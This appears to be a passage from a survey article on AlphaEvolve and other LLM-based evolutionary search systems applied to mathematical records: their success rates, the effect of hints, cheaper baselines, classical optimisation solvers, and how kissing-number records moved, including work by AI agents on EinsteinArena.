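| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (smaller is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| Points in a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (smaller is better) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Exponent comparing sums with differences (larger is better) | 1.0598 | 1.1219 |
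| Exponent comparing differences with sums (larger is better) | 1.2715 | about 1.21 |
| Longest sequence of discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 380 |

The 23 improvements vary a lot in size. The one for the minimum overlap problem is in the sixth decimal place. In the kissing problem, AlphaEvolve raised the record in dimension 11 by one sphere, and others have since beaten that result.

The 36 ties are even harder to interpret. For several classical inequalities, mathematicians had already proved the best constant, so a tie was the best possible outcome. AlphaEvolve often proposed the right function in one or two steps, which the team attributed partly to the model recognising a well-known inequality. Other ties come from searches for counterexamples to famous conjectures, including Sendov's conjecture about polynomials and Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs. The team found none, but no system could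 have found any if the conjectures are true.

The boundary between the groups is also unclear. Packing copies of a shape into a larger copy counts as one problem, although the team tried dozens of shapes and numbers of copies and improved only a few, so the 34% is a rough figure. It still shows that FunSearch's four successes were not a fluke. Davis had wondered whether the approach would work on anything else, and after the May announcement he wrote that the number and breadth of the new problems gave a clear positive answer. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models achieve "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", and a survey like this records at least some of those failures.

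### An autocorrelation inequality

Take a random number between −1/4 and 1/4, described by a probability density f. Add a second, independent number with the same density. The sum lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and its density is the autocorrelation

(f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx.

The problem is to choose f so that the peak of this density is as low as possible. The peak can't be below 1, because the density has total area 1 over an interval of length 1. If f is uniform, f ∗ f is a triangle with a peak of 2. The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) lowers the peak to π/2, or about 1.5708. Mathematicians once conjectured that this was the best possible.

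One can beat π/2 by dividing the interval into equal pieces, making f constant on each, and adjusting the heights by computer. Ten pieces are enough. The record before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992, and the best proved lower bound is 1.28.

The team told AlphaEvolve about the method behind the earlier record, which picks a promising direction of change and moves as far in it as is useful. AlphaEvolve developed search programs that refined this idea and brought the peak down to 1.5032, closing about 3% of the gap between the earlier record and the lower bound. Damek Davis (not the Ernest Davis quoted above) then tried a range of other optimisation methods and could not improve on this result. The best functions are very irregular, with no visible pattern that a person could have guessed.

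A related problem is to make f ∗ f as flat as possible, measured by a ratio that can't exceed 1. The record was 0.88922, and a quick experiment with AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.8962. Christopher Boyer and Zane Kun Li then independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust all the heights in the direction that improves the score fastest. After seeing this, the team ran their experiment for longer. AlphaEvolve also found gradient-based methods after a few hours, and eventually reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps.

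Whether a problem counts as a success depends partly on how long the team worked on it. If the team had stopped after the quick experiment, and Boyer and Li had published a little earlier, this problem would count as a failure instead of one of the largest improvements in the paper.

### Nikodym sets

The second case uses a finite plane like the one for cap sets, but with coordinates from a number system of q elements instead of three, so the plane has q² points. A Nikodym set is a set N of points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to N. The whole plane is a Nikodym set, so the challenge is to leave out as many points as possible. Each point left out must lie on a line with no other missing point, and each point kept must lie on a line with no missing points.

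When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians know how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. AlphaEvolve, without any hints, left out only on the order of q log q. Ignoring constant factors, for q = 101² the known construction leaves out about a million of the plane's 104 million points, and AlphaEvolve's leaves out about 94,000.

The team then repeated the experiment, but told AlphaEvolve in the prompt that a set of size q² − q^(3/2), up to a smaller error term, was possible, without saying how to build it. AlphaEvolve immediately began to leave out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and later found several different constructions that left out the full q^(3/2), up to the error term.

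Georgiev and colleagues call this curious and do not explain it. The formula may have led the model to draw on the published construction in its training data. Or the model may have stopped refining a weak construction once the prompt indicated that a much better one existed. Some of the difference could also be luck, because the paper reports only one comparison and results vary between runs. If the first explanation is right, the hint would be less useful for an open problem, which has no published construction to draw on.

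In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve and the mathematicians took turns. Its first construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think, a Google model for mathematical reasoning, had trouble analysing. The team replaced them by hand with simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument. The result was better than both AlphaEvolve's construction and the previous record, and Tao wrote a separate paper about it. (For the closely related Kakeya sets, Google's systems went from a construction to a formal proof in one case.)

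### A failure: the Erdős discrepancy problem

The goal in this problem is to find a long, balanced sequence of +1s and −1s. For every step size d, the running total of the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on must stay within a fixed distance of zero.

If the limit is 1, the longest sequence has 11 terms, and a short argument rules out a twelfth. For each step size, the running total must return to zero after every second term, so the terms cancel in pairs. Suppose the first term is +1. Then the second is −1 (in steps of 1), and the fourth is +1 (in steps of 2). The third is −1 because it cancels the fourth, and the sixth is +1 because it cancels the third. The fifth cancels the sixth, so it is −1, which makes the tenth +1 and the ninth −1. The twelfth would then have to be −1 to cancel the sixth in steps of 6 and +1 to cancel the ninth in steps of 3, which is impossible.

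If the limit is 2, the longest sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 without guidance before its progress slowed. In a new experiment, the team advised it to try sequences that are multiplicative or nearly so. A sequence is multiplicative if the term in position mn is the product of the terms in positions m and n whenever m and n share no factor. With this advice, AlphaEvolve reached 380 terms in the same amount of time, which is more than the 344 possible for an exactly multiplicative sequence but less than a third of the maximum.

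The score was the length of the balanced opening part, plus a fraction for how close the next term came to working. As the case of limit 1 shows, a conflict can result from much earlier choices. A search that has reached 200 terms may have to undo a large part of them to go further, and this score does little to reward that. Georgiev and colleagues observe more generally that AlphaEvolve works well with a smooth score that it can improve gradually, and sometimes does poorly without one. They think a hint to use a SAT solver might have helped here, but they ran out of time to try it.

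### Hints and expert users

In several other experiments a hint also changed the result:

| Problem | Without the hint | Hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points left out of a Nikodym set | Order of q log q | About q^(3/2) is possible | About q^(3/2) |
| Sequence of discrepancy 2 | 200 terms | Try multiplicative sequences | 380 terms |
| Difference bases (smaller is better) | Did not beat 2.6571 | Code for Singer difference sets | 2.6390, a record |
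| Hardy–Littlewood inequality, generaliser mode (true value 1.5675) | 1.5 | An earlier construction | About 1.533 |

Some of these hints contain much more of the solution than others. A difference base is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and its score is the square of its size divided by n. The set 0, 1, 4, 6 has all the differences from 1 to 6 and scores 4²/6, about 2.667. The previous record was a set of 128 numbers whose differences cover 1 to 6,166. AlphaEvolve beat it only after the team gave it working code for Singer difference sets, a known family of sets. So people chose the main mathematical idea, and the system used it to find a better set.

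The advice was less specific for the problem of choosing as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had guessed that 112 points were possible, but had not found such a set in many months. The team told AlphaEvolve that the best sets were probably almost symmetric, with the axes perhaps slightly off-centre, and had most of their points near the edge. AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 points after a few days. The paper reports no run without this advice, so the effect of the advice is unknown.

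Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve "has always performed much better" for users who were experts on the problem, but they give no figures. They also got better at writing prompts as they went along. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that even encouragement, such as "You can do this", seemed to help, though nobody knows why.

This makes it hard to say how much work the system saves. Georgiev and colleagues write that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because a first experiment may be quick to set up and still need many revisions before its constraints and scores match what the user wants. The 34% is therefore the success rate of AlphaEvolve when used by Georgiev and three colleagues,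 one of whom is among the best-known mathematicians alive.

### Computing power and choice of model

The team used the first autocorrelation problem to test how the system's settings affect its speed. They varied the number of parallel threads. Each thread calls the language model and scores programs mostly on its own, but shares its best constructions with the others. They averaged 100 runs with 2 threads, 40 runs with 5, 20 runs with 10 and 10 runs with 20.

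The runs with 20 threads beat the old record much sooner than those with 2, but needed more calls to the model in total. Using more threads therefore saves time but costs more money. The results were noisy, and the average for 20 threads comes from only ten runs.

They also compared 20 runs using a strong language model with 50 using a much cheaper one. The strong model's price was about 15 times as high for input text and 30 times as high for output text. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were of similar length, it cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much overall. The team could beat the earlier record for a few dollars in model fees by using the cheap model in many runs.

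This figure is striking, but it comes from a problem that the team describes as simple. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheap one occasionally. The team suspects that the cheap model adds variety, but gives no numbers for this comparison.

### What the tool is good for

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics", which nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes too long to find by hand. They write that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. They suggest using it to sort problems by difficulty and labeling those it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard".

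In a blog post quoted in a Physics Forums thread, *AlphaEvolve*, Tao wrote that in many cases the results resemble what an expert user of traditional optimisation software might achieve. In Google DeepMind's company update *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), he emphasises that mathematicians can now quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples, or check their beliefs about which objects are extreme, before they try to prove anything.

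One problem in the survey concerns an inequality between the roots of a polynomial and its critical points, where the roots must add up to zero. The inequality contains two constants, and the team believed they knew exactly which pairs make it true. To confirm this, they used AlphaEvolve to search for polynomials that violate the inequality for all the other pairs, but for some pairs it found none.

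The human team made the mistake when, in one step, they used a bound that is exact only if all the roots have the same size. In the most important case, the roots are real, and an odd number of real numbers of the same size can't add up to zero unless they are all zero. The team corrected their description and conjectured two sharper inequalities, which the mathematician Tang then proved.

People also noticed things that AlphaEvolve missed. It set a new record for packing 11 hexagons into a larger one, but Johann Schellhorn, who refined the result, pointed out that the arrangement was not completely symmetric. Making it symmetric would have been an obvious step for a person.

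### Chosen problems and missing baselines

The team mostly chose problems that suit the method, with an object to build and a number to improve. Even on these, AlphaEvolve could usually work on either the upper or the lower bound, but not both. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do in mathematics generally, where many questions have no score to improve.

The survey also doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve did better than people or other software would have done with the same effort. Gómez-Serrano estimates that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team got comparable results in a day or two, often in fields they didn't know well. His guess is informed and plausible, but nobody measured how long an expert would take.

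Comparisons with older papers are not much better. The researchers who first established that seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch each other needed about four months of processor time for one solution and about one month for another. AlphaEvolve found a numerical solution in two hours, with an error of around 10⁻²³. But the earlier researchers also proved that an exact solution exists, and AlphaEvolve's solution would still need such a proof. Their computers were also more than ten years older.

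AlphaEvolve's results on one problem were later checked against exact answers. The problem is to write N! = 1 × 2 × … × N as a product of N factors so that the smallest factor is as large as possible. For N = 4, the best choice is 24 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3. AlphaEvolve started from the results of a program by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, and the paper lists 20 values of N between 140 and 510 for which it improved on them. A group that included Sutherland and Tao then computed the exact answers with integer programming, a standard technique for optimisation with whole numbers. AlphaEvolve had found the best possible value in 10 of the 20 cases and was 1 to 3 short in the others.

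## Comparisons with simpler methods and standard solvers

In 2026 several groups tested whether simpler methods could match AlphaEvolve on some of its problems. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so most of them used open systems that run a similar loop, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. These systems are reasonable stand-ins. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports that a pipeline built on OpenEvolve set records for the number of ones a table of zeros and ones can hold while avoiding a forbidden pattern. Another open system, CodeEvolve, matches or beats AlphaEvolve on 5 of 9 problems, according to *The Little Scientist* (2026).

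### Two baselines for 20 dollars

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine problems from Google DeepMind's first AlphaEvolve report, allowing each method 20 dollars in model fees per problem. The elaborate method was Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve. It keeps several islands of programs, evaluates which program to modify next, rejects new programs too similar to old ones, and learns which of several language models to call.

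One baseline, independent sampling, repeatedly asks the model to solve the problem from scratch and keeps the best program. The other, conditioned sampling, asks for programs in batches of 20. For each batch after the first, it shows the model three programs from the previous batch with their scores. It picks these at random from the programs that ran without an error, so a good program is no more likely to be chosen than a poor one. After ten batches, it starts over without any earlier programs.

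All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompt, which contained very little mathematical advice. The table includes AlphaEvolve's results for reference only, because its budget is unknown and probably much larger.

| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
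| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Largest over smallest distance, squared, 16 points (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
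| Heilbronn problem, 11 points in a triangle (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, dimension 11 (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All the methods reached the same value on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while independent sampling won on two and lost on five. So conditioned sampling was about as good as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling was somewhat worse. Both sampling methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because a computer can test many independent programs at once.

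The comparison was not biased against ShinkaEvolve. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, Gideoni did part of the work there as an intern, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs. The team also adjusted some of its settings because it could not compete under the defaults.

But Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because testing all three methods cost more than 70 dollars each time. A single run can mislead, as Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution or Illusion?*, where they ran three open pipelines 40 times each on five tasks. On the circle problem, OpenEvolve averaged 2.547 per run, but its best of 40 runs reached 2.623. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve came first when each pipeline had one run, but EvoX came first when each had 40. A second ShinkaEvolve run could therefore have changed the count of four and six.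 The overall pattern is more reliable than that count, since Gideoni and colleagues got similar results outside mathematics. For instance, conditioned sampling beat a purpose-built system in 6 of 10 machine-learning competitions.

### Prompts and formulations

The prompt that ShinkaEvolve supplies for the circle problem includes expert advice, such as varying the sizes of the circles, placing larger ones near the centre, and using a particular optimisation library. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with one that did little more than state the problem, leaving everything else unchanged. All three runs with the expert prompt reached the best known value, compared with one of the three runs with the plain prompt.

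With only six runs, chance alone would put three of the four successes in the expert group one time in five, even if the prompt made no difference. The advice also didn't help other methods. With the expert prompt, independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and conditioned sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. The team suspects that the hints were written to counter mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make. If so, comparing two systems using the same expert prompt isn't necessarily fair either.

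The formulation of a problem, which people choose before the search starts, had a larger effect. It determines which objects a program may submit. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each must be non-negative beyond some distance from zero, and under certain conditions the product of the two distances can't fall below a constant C. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on C, and a smaller bound is better.

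Mathematicians had built such a function by multiplying a bell curve by a sum of four Hermite polynomials, a standard family, and got a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the study kept this formulation, and all got 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials instead of four and rescaled them to avoid numerical trouble. For another 20 dollars each, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as the earlier search had.

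The team concludes that the search space limits how good a result can be, and that simple and elaborate methods reach that limit about equally well. The uncertainty inequality fits this conclusion, since the original search had only a handful of numbers to choose. So does a test in which the team restricted the radii in the circle problem to 0.1 and all three methods stopped at 2.514. The problems with the widest search spaces do not fit. For sums and differences of sets, a program may submit a set of any size, and the four results in the table are all different. The methods had not reached a common limit there, so the quality of the search could still matter.

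Software may eventually take over the job of choosing the formulation. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model and evolutionary search to rewrite optimisation problems so that a standard solver finishes them sooner, and it reached up to 5.5 times the speed of the best alternatives. That task is narrower than deciding to allow eight polynomials, a decision that changed what the search could find as well as how fast it ran.

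### The gap in dimension 11

On the kissing problem in dimension 11, AlphaEvolve found 593 points, one more than the previous record of 592. The cheap runs all fell far short of that record. ShinkaEvolve found 402 points, both baselines found 438, and OpenEvolve, which Gideoni and colleagues tried separately with OpenAI models, found 348.

One reason may be that language models tend to write down the vectors from scratch instead of extending a known arrangement, as Gideoni and colleagues observed. AlphaEvolve may also have had more computing time, better hints or a better starting point. The study did not control these conditions for AlphaEvolve, so it cannot separate the explanations.

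Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at much larger budgets. They point to later work on formal proofs, where a very simple pipeline kept up with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But proving theorems is a different task, and methods that perform equally well at 20 dollars may not do so at 2,000. Gideoni and colleagues' own data give little support for their expectation on this problem. When they included programs generated beyond the 20-dollar limit, the baselines improved on three other problems but not on this one.

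### Equal budgets in tokens

Comparing methods by the number of programs they generate can also be unfair. An evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and gets longer as the search goes on, while a request for a fresh solution contains only the problem. A follow-up paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), measured the difference in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes and that providers charge for. Each program from an evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. An experiment that gives both methods the same number of programs therefore gives evolution about six times the computing budget.

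The team recalculated the cost of 600 runs, covering three pipelines on five tasks, all with OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini. At equal cost, evolution's margin over independent sampling was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations, and slightly negative in one of those. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%. These margins probably understate evolution's advantage, because independent sampling had almost stopped improving at the largest budget compared, while evolution had not.

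Oved and colleagues call the advantage of evolutionary search "often an accounting artifact". That may be a fair description of a 5% margin in practical tasks such as scheduling, but 5% is very large in the search for mathematical records. On the circle problem, two of the pipelines kept a lead of 4%, or about 0.1 in the sum of the radii, whereas AlphaEvolve had improved the human record by only about 0.002. So with this small model, independent sampling was not close to the record at any price the team tested, although it had reached 2.632 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

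### How much search is enough

Conditioned sampling shows the model earlier programs but does not favour the good ones. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested the next simplest method, which keeps only the best program. In each round, the model writes 512 edited versions of that program, and the best of these replaces it if it scores at least as high. The method has no islands or archive of older programs.

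On the circle problem, a 20-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware can run reached 2.6359831 after 14 rounds, which took under five hours on eight graphics processors. That was the best value in any published paper, though it beat the previous best by less than a hundred-millionth. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, another small model reached 0.380898, better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923 but worse than the 0.380876 reached by a system that trains its model during the search.

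Beck and colleagues then tried to improve the method on the overlap problem by adding features that larger systems use. They kept several top programs instead of one, added programs chosen for variety, ran separate populations ("islands"), and showed the model the output of its code. None improved the results significantly, and most made them worse. FunSearch had done better with ten islands than with one, but with a weaker model and on a different kind of problem. Both findings come from a few runs on one problem each, so neither is strong evidence about islands in general.

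On sums and differences of sets, the method got stuck at 1.1095, the same value that ShinkaEvolve had reached. Independent sampling and retraining the model did no better. Beck and colleagues traced this to the starting program, which looked for sets of whole numbers below 250. The best known sets are spread thinly over a range that can run into the millions. When they removed the starting program, mentioned this wide spread in the prompt and switched to another model, the result rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's score. They made these changes together, so the hint may not explain all of the improvement.

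*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for an elaborate search. When progress stalls, a language model rewrites the rules of the search, such as which programs to build on and whether to ask for small edits or a new design. With 100 programs per run, EvoX matched or beat every other open system on seven of eight tasks with GPT-5, and on all eight with Gemini 3 Pro.

A table in an appendix to the paper also gives results for a search that picks earlier programs at random, much like conditioned sampling. It lists the best of three runs for the seven purely mathematical tasks.

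| Problem (better direction) | GPT-5, random | GPT-5, EvoX | Gemini 3 Pro, random | Gemini 3 Pro, EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles in a square (higher) | 2.5000 | 2.6360 | 2.5853 | 2.6360 |
| Circles in a rectangle (higher) | 2.2783 | 2.3600 | 2.3652 | 2.3658 |
| Heilbronn, triangle (higher) | 0.0285 | 0.0339 | 0.0329 | 0.0365 |
| Heilbronn, convex region (higher) | 0.0198 | 0.0272 | 0.0298 | 0.0296 |
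| Distance ratio, 16 points in the plane (lower) | 13.00 | 12.89 | 12.89 | 12.89 |
| Distance ratio, 14 points in space (lower) | 4.46 | 4.18 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.4607 | 1.4609 | 1.4561 | 1.4558 |

With GPT-5, random selection did clearly worse than EvoX on six of the seven problems. With Gemini 3 Pro, most of EvoX's advantage disappeared. Random selection came within 0.03% of EvoX or beat it on five problems, and fell well short only on circles in a square and Heilbronn's problem in a triangle.

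The advantage that remains looks real. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Moving one point changes many triangles, so a good arrangement usually comes from improving an earlier one. Using a different model, Oved and colleagues found that evolution helped most on this problem. But Gideoni and colleagues matched EvoX's best score, 0.0365, by showing the model randomly chosen earlier programs and making many more attempts. This suggests that EvoX mainly saves time and money. Liu and colleagues report that EvoX passed 0.031 on this problem for less than a dollar, while doing so cost $7.60 with ShinkaEvolve and $15.40 with OpenEvolve.

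Other claims of better search rest more on results from engineering tasks than from mathematics. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer to ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve that describes each program's strategy in words and groups similar strategies. It reports its largest gains on computer-systems tasks, where very different designs can work, with an average gain of 20.6% across four such tasks.

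### Packing problems without a language model

Software for solving some of AlphaEvolve's problems, known as global optimisation solvers, had existed for years. A solver takes a list of unknowns, the conditions they must satisfy and a quantity to maximise or minimise. It looks for good solutions while splitting the space of possibilities into regions and computing a limit on how good a solution in each region could be. It discards every region where no solution could beat the best one found so far. If no regions are left, it has proved that the best solution found is optimal, which AlphaEvolve's search cannot do.

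Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, gave packing problems to two such solvers, the commercial FICO Xpress and the open SCIP. For circles in a unit square, the unknowns are the centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ of each circle. The task is to make the sum of the radii as large as possible under these conditions:

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, so that each circle lies inside the square;

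(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair, so that no two circles overlap.

For 32 circles, that makes 96 unknowns and 496 pairs. The team added one more condition, that the total area of the circles cannot exceed the area of the square. They typically let a solver try random starting points for 5,000 seconds and then search for another 10,000, about four hours in all on a single processor thread. They did this with several solver settings and kept the best result. These are some of the records that fell:

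| Problem (better direction) | Earlier record | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii (higher) | 2.93794 (AlphaEvolve) | 2.93957 |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon, relative size (lower) | 3.93010 (AlphaEvolve) | 3.92451 |
| 12 hexagons in a hexagon, relative size (lower) | 3.94192 (AlphaEvolve) | 3.94165 |
| 10 triangles in a pentagon, relative size (lower) | 2.71218 (2012) | 2.67560 |
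| 9 equal circles in an ellipse, area divided by π (lower) | 12.403 | 12.271 |

In all, the solvers improved 22 packings of regular polygons, most of which dated from 2002 to 2022. The team also lists its packing of 11 cubes in a larger cube as an improvement, but its value of 2.89445 seems only to match the AlphaEvolve record that Georgiev and colleagues had already reported.

The solvers often found good solutions quickly. On the circle problems, they typically got within 1% of the best known value in a few seconds, and on polygons in about 18 minutes, not counting the time spent on random starts. The best ellipse packings took less than a minute to find. Proving optimality was much harder. For polygons, the solvers did so only for up to five pieces, and from six pieces on, their bound was generally no better than the one obtained by comparing areas.

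Berthold and Pólik work for the company that sells Xpress, and their three co-authors are at the institute that develops SCIP, so they have an interest in making the solvers look good. But anyone can check the packings, so this interest affects the choice of problems more than the results. The team did not measure how often a solver would beat AlphaEvolve across all of AlphaEvolve's problems, and they say the kissing problem is poorly suited to solvers because the number of pairs of spheres grows too fast.

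The solvers also depended on human expertise. The circle conditions are textbook material, but the team needed a theorem about systems of inequalities for polygons and a new way to express that a circle lies inside an ellipse. Small choices in how the problem was written had large effects. In one test on 750 polygon packings, the solvers found a packing in 734 cases when the team included a condition on the distance between centres that was already implied by the others, and in 416 cases without it. Numbering the pieces from left to right, a common way to avoid searching the same arrangement many times, made the result worse in 539 cases and better in 2.

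AI search and standard software differ less than they seem to. Berthold and colleagues point out that OpenEvolve's final program for the circle problem passes the problem to an optimiser in a common Python library. EvoX's best circle program uses the same type of optimiser. In both cases, the language model wrote down the conditions, picked a sensible starting arrangement and called existing software to do the rest, as the solver team had done by hand.

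### Where the ability lies

For packing problems with a few dozen objects, much of the ability comes from the numerical optimiser, which is decades-old technology. The language model formulates the problem correctly and writes working code around the optimiser, without an expert in optimisation. This is useful, and the EvoX appendix shows that stronger models need less help from the search to do it. But a record found this way is weak evidence of new mathematical ideas.

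Harder problems clearly require some search. The evidence favours letting the model build on earlier programs, but is much weaker for any particular way of choosing them. Elaborate selection can save a lot of money, but Beck and colleagues got most of the benefit by keeping a single program. How the problem is formulated matters at least as much, and can make every method look equally good or equally bad. For sums and differences of sets, a starting program that searched the wrong range of numbers held back several methods.

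Simple methods matched some of AlphaEvolve's results with 20 dollars or an afternoon on one processor, so computing power was not the main obstacle to those. It may have been the main obstacle in dimension 11. Testing this would require giving a simple method the same budget, prompt and starting program that AlphaEvolve had for that problem, and Google DeepMind has not published enough about the original run for anyone to do this.

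## How the kissing-number records have moved since 2022

Since 2022, mathematicians, programmers and AI agents have raised the record kissing number in at least 39 dimensions, most of them in 2026. The records show who improves on a machine-made construction after it is announced, how they do it, and how soon.

### Dimension 11 and EinsteinArena

The record in dimension 11 stood at 582 for roughly 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral student at Aalto University in Finland, raised it to 592 in a 2022 preprint, which also set records of 510 in dimension 10 and 1,932 in dimension 14. He looked only at highly symmetric arrangements, which made the search much smaller. AlphaEvolve raised the dimension 11 record to 593 in May 2025. That October, Ganzhinov called the bound "still quite weak" and predicted that it could go "well beyond 600", according to the Helsinki Institute for Information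 Technology's news item *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*.

The bound passed 600 within about seven months, on EinsteinArena, a website that researchers at the company Together AI and at Stanford University opened on 19 March 2026. The site is for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out long tasks, running code as they go. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone's agent can register, download the scoring program and the best solutions so far, submit a better one, and discuss methods with other agents on a message board.

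For the kissing problem, the organisers asked for 594 spheres. The score allows partial credit by measuring total overlap. Each pair of spheres whose centres are less than 2 apart adds the missing distance to the score, so a valid arrangement scores exactly 0.

The first submissions were far from valid. An agent called Gradient got the overlap down to 0.156, and other agents, including CHRONOS, could improve its arrangement only slightly. Then alpha_omega_agents submitted a very different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. CHRONOS, alpha_omega_agents and KawaiiCorgi refined this one, keeping the same 17,088 pairs of spheres in or near contact and reducing the overlap by many orders of magnitude.

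When the overlap was about 10⁻¹⁰, the agent KawaiiCorgi stopped minimising the official score and began minimising the squared differences between inner products of sphere centres and 2. Every centre is at distance 2 from the origin, so two spheres touch when the inner product of their centres is exactly 2. The squared differences vary smoothly and suit a standard least-squares algorithm. The overlap fell to about 10⁻⁵⁰.

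Even an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ makes an arrangement invalid, and computing more decimal places can't prove that the overlap reaches zero. But KawaiiCorgi noticed that most of the inner products were now extremely close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1, which suggested that an exact arrangement existed close to this one. The agent rounded the values, and the resulting arrangement had no overlap.

Bianchi and colleagues then had agents look for arrangements of more than 594 spheres. The same method reached 600 fairly easily. One agent compared the arrangements for 594 to 600 and found the same 496 vectors in all of them. It kept these, allowed the other vectors to have non-integer coordinates, and found an arrangement of 604 spheres.

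A person can follow why this arrangement works. All its vectors have length 2, so no two may have an inner product above 2. The first eight coordinates form four pairs. Most of the 496 shared vectors have entries of 1 or −1 in three of the first eight positions, each from a different pair, and in one of the last three positions. Of the 108 new vectors, 96 have entries of 1 or −1 in both positions of one pair, plus a part of length √2 in the last three coordinates. If that part pointed along a coordinate axis, the inner product with a shared vector could reach 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is too large. The agent instead used the tilted directions (2, 1, 2)/3, (2, −2, −1)/3 and (1, 2, −2)/3, which are perpendicular to each other. None of their entries is larger than 2/3, so the inner product is at most 1 + (2/3)√2, or about 1.94. The remaining 12 vectors combine two of the tilted directions.

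Bianchi and colleagues credit the interaction between agents rather than any single strong run. This is plausible for the 594 spheres, because KawaiiCorgi started from another agent's arrangement, but nobody gave the same agents the problem separately for comparison. The team reconstructed the paper's family tree of submissions from numerical similarity, using a cut-off they chose by hand. The site also doesn't collect information on who runs each agent, so we can't tell how much help the agents got from their owners.

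By May 2026, agents had improved on the best earlier result for 11 of the site's 15 problems. Some of these gains are tiny or doubtful. For example, the new value for the distance ratio of 16 points, 12.88923, is the same value Gideoni and colleagues got from $20 of repeated sampling.

### Dimensions 12 and 17 to 21

The record in dimension 12 stood at 840 from 1971 until June, when Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun (2026) raised it to 841 in *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*. They first studied the old arrangements, most of which consist of two blocks of 60 vectors, each block using a different half of the twelve coordinates, and 720 "bridge" vectors that use both halves. They kept the bridge vectors fixed and searched numerically for blocks that fit them. They found that 48 of the 60 vectors in each block had room to move, and proved that there are infinitely many different arrangements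 of 840.

They then used these flexible arrangements as starting points for an optimiser that treats the points as particles repelling each other. It found 841 points with every inner product strictly below 1/2. The work relied on heavy computation, but people supplied the structure the search started from.

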